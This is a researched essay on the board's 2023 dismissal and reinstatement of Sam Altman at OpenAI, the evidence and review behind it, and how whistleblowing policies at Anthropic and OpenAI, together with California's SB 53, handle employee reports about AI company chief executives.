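Some colleagues had been writing down their doubts about Altman well before 2023. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal memos and private notes. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), these included material compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found the competitor Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz described the material as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations".

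The investigation also described complaints from before Altman ran OpenAI. NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying* reports that senior staff at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to dismiss him over his management and lack of transparency. Partners at Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman later led, complained to its co-founder Paul Graham. According to NDTV, Graham told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". In 2024 Graham had publicly denied that Y Combinator fired Altman.

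If these accounts are accurate, people at three organisations had similar doubts. But they complained to three different sets of people, and OpenAI's directors had no shared record to consult. Old complaints are easy to reinterpret once someone becomes famous, though, and reporters who look for critics will find more of them than a board would by asking at random.

### From private conversations to a memo

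Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had taken some of her criticism directly to Altman. Sutskever's memo included her written review of Altman, and one section alleged "subtle retaliation" after she had given him feedback. In recorded testimony, Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also said he created chaos and was at times deceptive with her and others. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she blamed Musk for the chaos, but this is probably an error, because Musk left the board the year she joined the company.

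Sutskever testified that he and Murati had talked about removing Altman "for a long time". He had considered it for at least a year before the vote, but said in his deposition that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which he got when other directors left in quick succession.

Sutskever then approached Toner. She told the jury that his confiding in her was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner said the decision had no single cause but followed "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Murati also voiced her own doubts to directors, according to the summary of Hagey's book.

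These informal warnings became a written case when the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo, though it might have come from all three directors, and he could not recall the exact words. The directors had good reason to want firmer evidence than conversation, but they asked the person making the accusation to collect it, and he already believed that they should dismiss Altman.

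Sutskever produced a 52-page memo. On its first page, he alleged that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a disappearing email. He also sent the board a separate memo about Brockman.

Sutskever did not send his memo to Altman because he believed that Altman, if he knew of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". In effect, Sutskever made his own conflict-of-interest rule by excluding the two directors he was accusing. A rule adopted beforehand would also have excluded them, and would probably have required that the memo go to an outside lawyer as well.

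### The dismissal and the reversal

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was leaving and that Murati would be interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company later that day. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes the board's explanation that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

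The directors were reluctant to say more. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and threatened that the executive team would quit if they did neither. Murati had supplied much of the evidence herself, so she did not need the directors to explain their case to her. She may have wanted them to defend it to everybody else, or she may have concluded that the company would not survive without Altman. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a profile of the people involved, says that she led the effort to reinstate him while she was interim chief executive.

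On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Shear did not know why the board had fired Altman, and he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

Outside pressure grew over the same weekend. Microsoft proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. NDTV, citing the *New Yorker*, says that the investment firm Thrive Capital delayed a planned investment and suggested it would invest only if Altman returned. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever later testified that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal.

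According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her argument was a serious one because, as a director of a nonprofit, she had a duty to its purpose rather than to the survival of its business. But it was unlikely to persuade employees whose jobs and shares depended on that business.

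OpenAI then announced a new initial board of three, with the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman returned as chief executive but did not at first regain his board seat. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last once the staff, the executives and the main investor opposed it.

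Accounts of these events conflict on several details.

| Detail | What the accounts say | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of Sutskever's file | His deposition describes a 52-page memo. NDTV, citing the *New Yorker*, gives more than 70 pages of documents, chats and images. | The larger figure may include attachments or the memo about Brockman. |
| Time he spent on it | News reports of the trial say he gathered evidence for about a year. In his deposition he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and wrote the memo after directors asked for screenshots. | He probably thought about removal for much longer than he spent collecting documents. |
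| What Microsoft released in India | Shopifreaks reports that it deployed GPT-4 through Bing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls it a test, and NDTV calls it an early version of ChatGPT. | These are probably descriptions of one limited release. |
| Date of the vote | *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives 16 November. The company dates the removal to 17 November. | The board may have voted the day before it announced the decision. |

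### How good Sutskever's evidence was

Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One section alleged that Altman had lied to her about whether Jason Kwon, another senior executive, thought a new model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He had thought at the time that he knew whether the model had gone through the safety board and whether Altman had been for or against that, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he did not know either.

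Sutskever also claimed in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He never asked Lightcap about it, or Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's departure from an earlier employer.

Sutskever had suggested people for the directors to interview, including two senior colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and could not recall discussing it with the other directors. Asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had since learned that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

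How much this weakens the case depends on how independent the incidents were. Suppose a director initially sees a 20% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads colleagues, and thinks each report is three times as likely if he does. Four independent reports would raise that chance to about 95%. If all four rest on one person's interpretation of events, they are worth little more than a single report, and the chance rises to only about 43%.

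The memo falls between these extremes. A screenshot preserves what someone wrote, so the directors did not depend entirely on Murati's word. But whoever selects the screenshots also decides which messages to leave out. Texts in which Altman seems to contradict himself could look quite different with the previous week's messages included.

Sutskever had also seen some of this behaviour himself. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Other entries concerned management more than honesty. One faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting another executive's demands, which might be a sign of weak leadership.

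The independent directors also had their own experience to draw on. Toner had found out for herself, rather than from Murati, that Altman had given the board wrong information about the safety approvals. If Toner's account is right, this is probably the strongest single item in the case, because somebody could check a specific statement to the board against a record.

Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that the process had been rushed because, he thought, the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. The criticism is fair, although he was a director himself and voted with the others. A few days would have been enough to interview the colleagues named in the memo and check whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone to the safety board. The directors could also have suspended Altman while outside lawyers did this work. An experienced chair with no executive job at OpenAI would probably have insisted on one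 of these steps.

All the main witnesses have interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Murati became interim chief executive because Altman was dismissed. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. Testimony that damages OpenAI's leadership could cost him a great deal of money, which makes it somewhat more credible.

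### Secrecy and the board's silence

Sutskever used a disappearing email because he worried that his memos would leak. He and Murati both worked for Altman, and the board might well have kept him despite their accusations. According to NDTV's account of the *New Yorker* investigation, Altman told Murati while she was interim chief executive that people on his side were "going all out" to find damaging information about his opponents, including her. Altman has more generally denied being dishonest. If he did say this, her caution was sensible.

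Secrecy also caused serious problems. The directors could not check the memo's claims widely without alerting Altman, so they did not hear his side. They could not quote it without exposing Murati, whom they had just put in charge of the company. Their explanation was therefore limited to one general sentence about candour, while Altman was known to the staff and free to speak for himself.

The directors could have said more without naming a source. The discrepancy over GPT-4's safety approvals, the release in India and the ownership of the Startup Fund were all matters between Altman and the board. A page setting out those three, with dates, would have given employees some evidence to consider. But the directors had reasons to hesitate. Altman might have sued over a public accusation that they could not fully prove, and some employees would have sided with him anyway because their shares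 were worth much more if he stayed.

It would have been better to solve this problem before the vote. Outside lawyers could have interviewed Murati and others in confidence, then written a short account that relied only on documents and on facts several people could confirm. The directors would then have had an explanation for Shear, Microsoft and the staff on the first day. An inquiry would have taken longer and increased the risk of Altman hearing about it, but a leak during a credible inquiry would probably have done less damage than the five days that followed the vote.

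### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors wanted an investigation into the allegations, and the new board agreed to one. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal as a member of the old board, was not on the committee, so he did not oversee an inquiry into his own decision.

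But the committee's members had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. NDTV, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Altman had written to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, after which "Bret handles the investigation". The final arrangement was close to this proposal. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, and both were prominent and did not owe their careers to Altman. Even so, someone facing an investigation should have no say in who runs it.

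WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and executives. They examined the issues that people had brought to the old board and others that they found themselves. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of less than a page. The main findings were as follows:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, and the board's public statement about it was accurate.
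- The decision did not stem from worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.
- The board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

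The last finding leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, because conduct that does not oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive may still justify it. The summary also omits whether Altman had misled the directors, which is what most outsiders wanted to know. WilmerHale endorsed the statement that he was not consistently candid as an accurate account of the board's reasons, but did not say whether the directors were right.

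The finding on safety is harder to reconcile with Toner's account, because two of the episodes she or others have described concerned safety reviews. Most likely, the directors had stopped trusting what Altman told them, including about safety, but were not alarmed by a particular product. This is only slightly reassuring, since the board exists partly to judge whether OpenAI's technology is safe.

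It is unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings to the committee and a summary of findings, but no written report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) says that the lawyers "submitted their report" and that OpenAI did not publish it. If no written report exists, a later director investigating a new complaint about Altman would have to reconstruct the earlier ones from interviews.

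After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Taylor said he and his colleagues had "unanimously concluded" that the two men were the right leaders. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart.

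The board also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees. The most important change for future complaints was a whistleblower hotline that all employees and contractors could use anonymously. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who would read a report about the chief executive, so its later written policies had to address that question. A hotline would have been of little use to Murati because she wanted to describe a pattern of behaviour and her messages would have identified her at once.

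### New evidence in 2026

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for their *New Yorker* investigation and reviewed previously undisclosed internal memos. They reported that some directors saw the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important role. One board member said Altman had a strong wish to please people in every conversation and almost no concern about the consequences of deceiving them.

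This reporting relied partly on people recalling events from more than two years earlier. AI Directory's *Report questions Sam Altman leadership, responds publicly* notes that Altman replied in a blog post. The following month, several of the same people gave evidence under oath, and Altman had to answer questions about it.

Murati was the most useful new witness. Before she testified, much of what the public knew of the case against Altman came from Sutskever's account of what she had told him. She herself testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told her the truth. This removes the objection that Sutskever might have misunderstood her, though it does not verify every incident in the memo.

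The former directors also stood by their account. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reports that jurors watched recorded testimony from a director who had voted to remove Altman, believing that his deception had fostered that culture. Musk's side chose these witnesses to support its case, and OpenAI has described the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor.

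Altman testified on 12 May. He denied being dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said there had been misunderstandings with the board and criticised how it had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was not aware of some of the accusations. That is plausible for some of them, because the old board dismissed him without first putting its evidence to him.

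### A misled board, a rushed decision or a power struggle

Toner and McCauley believe that Altman misled a board whose main job was to supervise him. The best evidence for this is that several people in different positions have described similar behaviour under oath, and that some of the episodes involved information the board clearly needed. Altman's explanation, that these were misunderstandings, could account for a few episodes but becomes less convincing as their number grows. Still, a chief executive who moves quickly and talks to many people will inevitably leave some of them with different impressions.

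WilmerHale's criticism of the process is also well founded, and Sutskever now agrees with much of it. The directors relied on a memo whose author had not checked its claims, and they did not ask Altman about them. Their statement that they had conducted a "deliberative review" is misleading about what they did in the final weeks. But they did not have to prove a breach to replace him, and after years of doubtful explanations from Altman, they might reasonably have thought they would learn nothing from one more conversation with him.

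The struggle for control of the board explains the timing better than either of these accounts. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and testified that he had at one point supported asking her to leave. If she had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the directors who distrusted him would have lost the majority they needed, so each side had a reason to act first.

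OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic during the weekend after it dismissed Altman. Sutskever said that Anthropic's leaders joined a call about taking over OpenAI's leadership, and that he opposed the idea while the other directors were more receptive. He did not know which side had approached the other first, and practical obstacles soon ended the plan. The talks show that the board was looking for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. They are weak evidence for the interpretation they have encouraged, that the directors dismissed him to bring about the merger, because Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and did not want the merger.

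A fight over board seats would also be likely if the directors' complaints were true. A chief executive who had misled a director would have reason to want her gone, and directors who no longer believed him would have reason to count votes. It would help to know what Altman told the board in winter 2022 about GPT-4's three enhancements, and which of them the safety committee had approved. The board's minutes and the committee's decisions, if they survive, could probably show both without relying on anyone's memory.

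## What AI developers' policies and the law say about reports on executives

In 2024, an Anthropic employee described in an online discussion how staff could report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on the risks of its models and the safeguards they require. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anyone who didn't trust that officer could go to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei handled such reports. She was Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

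A reader pointed out that someone with a concern about the chief executive would want to reach a director other than Dario or Daniela. The employee thought going to Daniela would be fine, but could see why contacting her about her brother might be uncomfortable. The employee, who would have emailed a different director, offered to suggest that Anthropic add this option to its policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published reporting policies, and California has passed a law on reports by AI developers' staff. All of them give more detail on how to send a report than on who should handle one about the chief executive.

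### Anthropic's route for breaches of its safety policy

An outside company ran the website for Anthropic's reporting line. People could open it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic, and they could log back in with a random password to answer questions without giving their names.

In December 2025 Anthropic published the policy behind the line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people at AI companies who are thinking of raising a concern, describes how the policy works in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports still went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, by then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. A report about Kaplan's behaviour went to the president.

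The policy therefore had a conflict rule for its usual recipient, but AIWI mentions none for the chief executive. By its account, a report about Dario Amodei would go to Kaplan, or to Daniela Amodei if Kaplan was also involved. The policy did not include the option that the employee had offered to suggest. In a new version of the RSP in October 2024, Anthropic had promised that reports about the officer could reach one or more directors. Sending them to Daniela Amodei keeps that promise because she is a director, but naming an independent director would also have kept it and would have answered the reader.

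Kaplan is probably harder to intimidate than most compliance chiefs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him as holding about 242 million shares, almost as many as chief executive Dario Amodei's 245 million. His stake was worth about $20 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 listing price of $83 a share, so he does not need Amodei's goodwill to make a living. But the stake also gives him a strong reason to avoid a scandal about Amodei, and he would be judging a fellow founder.

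The policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic said that other policies covered other misconduct, but those policies were not public in December 2025. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) listed three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous line for RSP breaches. A complaint that the chief executive had misled directors about an acquisition would not fit any of them.

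AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. No other frontier developer had publicly promised this. AIWI also credited Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That is slightly generous, because California's law requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting process took effect two weeks later. However, the law did not require developers to publish their policies, and most of Anthropic's competitors did not publish theirs.

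### The directors and trustees above Anthropic's chief executive

Other readers in the 2024 discussion asked whether any director was independent enough to hear a complaint about the Amodeis fairly. One argued that outsiders should assume a chief executive has chosen his own board unless there is evidence that he hasn't. Another replied that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, had chosen one director and that investors had probably chosen another.

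The Trust has since chosen more directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who had elected each director by early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat was vacant. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Hastings is the lead independent director, and Liddell and Narasimhan make up a safety and risk committee. Any of these three would be a better person than the president to receive a report about her brother.

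They would also be close to having the votes to act on it. If the Trust fills all four of its seats, its directors hold four of the seven votes. With one seat empty they had three of six, and loops adds that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. It would be strange for a chief executive to cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, and a court might not allow it. Filling the vacant seat would prevent the problem.

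The trustees are further from the staff. Anthropic said in 2023 that they elect and remove directors and receive notice of certain major decisions, but it described no role for them in hearing reports from employees. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They could, however, replace independent directors who ignored a serious report about him. The Trust is therefore the natural next step in up-the-ladder reporting at Anthropic, and a better one than most companies have, because the people above a board usually own shares in the company.

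Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, according to Financial Express, and sits on the committee that nominates directors. In a British listed company, a concern about the chief executive can normally go to the chair, but at Anthropic the chair is his sister and a fellow executive.

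### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October it became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long, and the revision of 12 January, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), has thirteen.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
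| Who can receive a report | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | The same people, plus the compliance team and security investigators |
| Who investigates | "Dedicated functions" inside the company | Usually the compliance, employee relations or security teams |
| Conflict rule | None | A check for conflicts of interest before a team takes the case |
| Recipient for reports about the chief executive, the general counsel or the head of compliance | Nobody named | Nobody named |
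| The board's part | "Certain categories" of concern go directly to the Audit Committee | OpenAI may notify the Audit Committee, and may take safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Deadlines | None | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days |

OpenAI's check for conflicts of interest is an improvement because it should keep investigators from handling complaints about a friend or a boss. But the teams that usually investigate are all made up of OpenAI employees, so they arguably all have a conflict when the complaint is about the chief executive. The policy does not name anyone outside management to take over in that case.

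The end of the process has a similar gap. The investigator takes his findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, but the chief executive has no manager. A sensible head of compliance would realise that the findings should go to the board, though she would be working this out during a case about the most powerful person in the company.

The 2026 text of OpenAI's policy is weaker than the 2024 text on concerns about leaders. In 2024 OpenAI had a process for sending some kinds of concern directly to the Audit Committee. Now it only "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, and OpenAI used the same word when it announced the revision. The company never published which kinds of concern went directly to the committee, so its practice may not have changed. Even so, an employee reading the current policy cannot count on the board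 hearing about any particular complaint.

The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the revision drops this prohibition. It assures staff that OpenAI cannot see the metadata that would identify them, promises to respect requests for anonymity, and broadly bans retaliation. The older prohibition was useful because a ban on retaliation alone would not clearly cover a case like the one at Barclays, where Jes Staley tried to find out who had written a letter but nobody accused him of punishing the writer.

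AIWI had given OpenAI a detailed critique of the 2024 version, although OpenAI said it was already working on the revision by then. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as wholly or partly met, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It calls the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. One improvement is that the compliance team now coordinates the work, whereas the legal team used to be heavily involved. A company's lawyers have to protect the company, which makes it awkward for them to receive a complaint about its leader.

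AIWI still finds it unclear how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives. It also notes that the policy gives a dissatisfied employee no way to appeal or to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's assessment is preliminary and based only on the policy's text, and it acknowledges that OpenAI may do more in practice than the policy says. But an employee deciding whether to report the chief executive has little besides that text to rely on.

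### Misconduct and safety concerns take different paths at OpenAI

Since January 2026, OpenAI has separated "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's policies on AI. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that a product could harm people. It can be about a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

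Only misconduct leads to a formal investigation. When someone escalates a safety concern, the compliance team asks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, and can take the matter to senior leadership, to an internal advisory group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This suits most disagreements about safety, because two competent researchers can disagree about whether a model needs another month of testing without either having done anything that calls for an investigation.

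Treating a complaint as a safety concern works poorly when the decision maker is the one withholding information. If the complaint were about the chief executive, the compliance team might ask him whether he had enough information, and he would truthfully say that he did.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, says OpenAI's nonprofit oversees safety decisions in the commercial company through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require measures against a risk. The nonprofit can also remove the commercial company's directors. The committee therefore has the authority to act on a safety concern, but the compliance team decides whether the concern reaches it.

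### What the other developers disclose

In July 2025 AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which more than 35 organisations and individuals signed. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, grades developers on how much they disclose. At the lowest level a company reveals only that it has a policy. At the next it publishes the policy, and at the highest it also publishes results, such as the number of reports and how many people left after making one. No developer had reached the highest level.

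By December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none or only fragments of their policies, according to AIWI. xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees" in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), part of the nonprofit's periodic grading of AI companies. Most of OpenAI's policy also applies only to its own employees, but OpenAI published it. The public has an interest in seeing these policies too, because a warning that gets lost inside a company may concern a risk to people outside it.

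In its later survey, the Institute asked developers who could receive a report, and the choices included a board member or board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic used the survey to disclose more about who its policy covered and how it protected confidentiality. Survey answers help people compare companies but are less useful to an employee, who needs to know the procedure the company will follow.

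AIWI cites an evaluation of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three. The evaluation covered Google as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Google DeepMind.

AIWI also surveyed people working at AI companies. One said of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former employee told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on how to report. People who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey can't measure how common these experiences are. Still, publishing a policy solves the problem they describe, because nobody has to ask for it.

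The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop its campaign. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This argument has some force for reports to outsiders that include technical details, but it barely applies to a rule about which director should hear a complaint.

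### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. That section protects some employees of frontier developers when they report certain dangers.

The section protects a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a testing team would normally qualify, but a finance director or an executive assistant probably would not, even though they may see more of the chief executive. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy does not limit its anonymous reporting line to covered employees, which is sensible.

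The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the rest of the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. The rest of the Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

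Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal process for these reports. They must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors.

The Act has one provision on reports about leaders. If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with the accused person in the quarterly round. The Act does not name anyone to act in that person's place or require an outside investigator or an independent committee.

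When a report accuses a senior leader, the relevant section of the Act removes only that person from the distribution list, and a company could comply by letting that person's deputy run the investigation. At Anthropic, a report accusing Dario Amodei could still go to Daniela Amodei, who is both an officer and a director. AIWI therefore overstates the section when it lists "separate escalation processes when misconduct involves senior leadership" among the Act's requirements.

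The quarterly round is nevertheless the most useful part of the Act for a concern about a chief executive, because independent directors eventually see the report. A general counsel who wanted to protect the chief executive could delay this but could not legally prevent it. Its weakness is that a report sent just after one round might not reach the directors for three months, and a developer can finish testing a model and release it in less time.

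The Act also makes it harder to punish an employee for reporting. If she shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the protection depends on whom she told. The section lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention directors, so an engineer who emails an independent director would have to argue that the director counts as a person with authority over her. Australian law avoids this difficulty by treating every director as an eligible recipient.

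Other laws add little on reports about executives. The European Union's Directive on whistleblowers requires an impartial person or department to follow up reports. OpenAI gives that role to its compliance team, which seems adequate for most complaints but questionable for one about the chief executive. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy also protects directors and shareholders who report breaches of EU law. In the United States, AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect people outside California from retaliation, but that protection would not determine who should receive their reports.

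### Which developers must have audit committee procedures

A company listed on an American stock exchange must have procedures for its audit committee to receive complaints about accounting and auditing. Most of the large frontier developers now belong to a listed company.

| Developer | Listed company | Reporting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Published for RSP breaches in December 2025 |
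| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Unpublished or in fragments at the end of 2025 |
| Meta | Meta | Unpublished or in fragments at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | None | Published in 2024 and revised in 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Private in July 2025 |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports the date of Anthropic's listing and describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has this status because the Trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, so Daniela Amodei can sit on Anthropic's. Anthropic must still have an audit committee, and no Anthropic executive can sit on it once the one-year allowance for new listings ends in November 2027.

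SpaceX, which listed in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), owns xAI, and Elon Musk runs both. By contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, so a concern about Hassabis can go to his manager in the ordinary way.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chair and chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so directors who dismissed him could soon lose their seats. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of general votes (50.1%), but they cannot use them to remove the four directors the Trust elects. Anthropic's independent directors are therefore freer to act on a serious complaint than Meta's, even though both companies have an audit committee.

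OpenAI is not a listed company but has an audit committee, and it can choose which complaints the committee handles. A listed developer could also send its audit committee complaints unrelated to its accounts, and would probably find this easier than setting up a separate route to the board for safety reports.

### A failed test recorded as passed

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. A developer tests whether a new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The model can, so it fails the test. On Monday, three days before the launch, the chief executive messages the head of testing, telling him to record a pass. Three engineers on the testing team see the message, and one decides to report it.

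At OpenAI she could use the Integrity Line. Her report would qualify as a safety concern and also as misconduct, because the chief executive intentionally broke a safety policy. She should report it as misconduct, because only misconduct reports lead to an investigation. The compliance team should acknowledge the report by Wednesday. It then has to check for conflicts of interest, choose an investigator and decide whether to tell the Audit Committee. The policy has no faster timetable for urgent cases, and the promised update might arrive almost a month after the launch.

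To stop the launch, someone would need to tell the Safety and Security Committee by Wednesday. But the policy connects that committee with safety concerns and the Audit Committee with misconduct. A careful head of compliance would call the chairs of both, but a nervous one might wait until the facts were clearer before calling either, and she could defend that decision under the policy as written.

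At Anthropic, the engineer could use the anonymous line for reporting breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Falsifying a dangerous-capability test would very probably count as a breach, and the report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of the policy also requires the company to prepare risk reports and arrange for outsiders to review some of them, so a falsified result might come to light later. But a reviewer who receives a table of test results can't easily tell that one of them has been changed.

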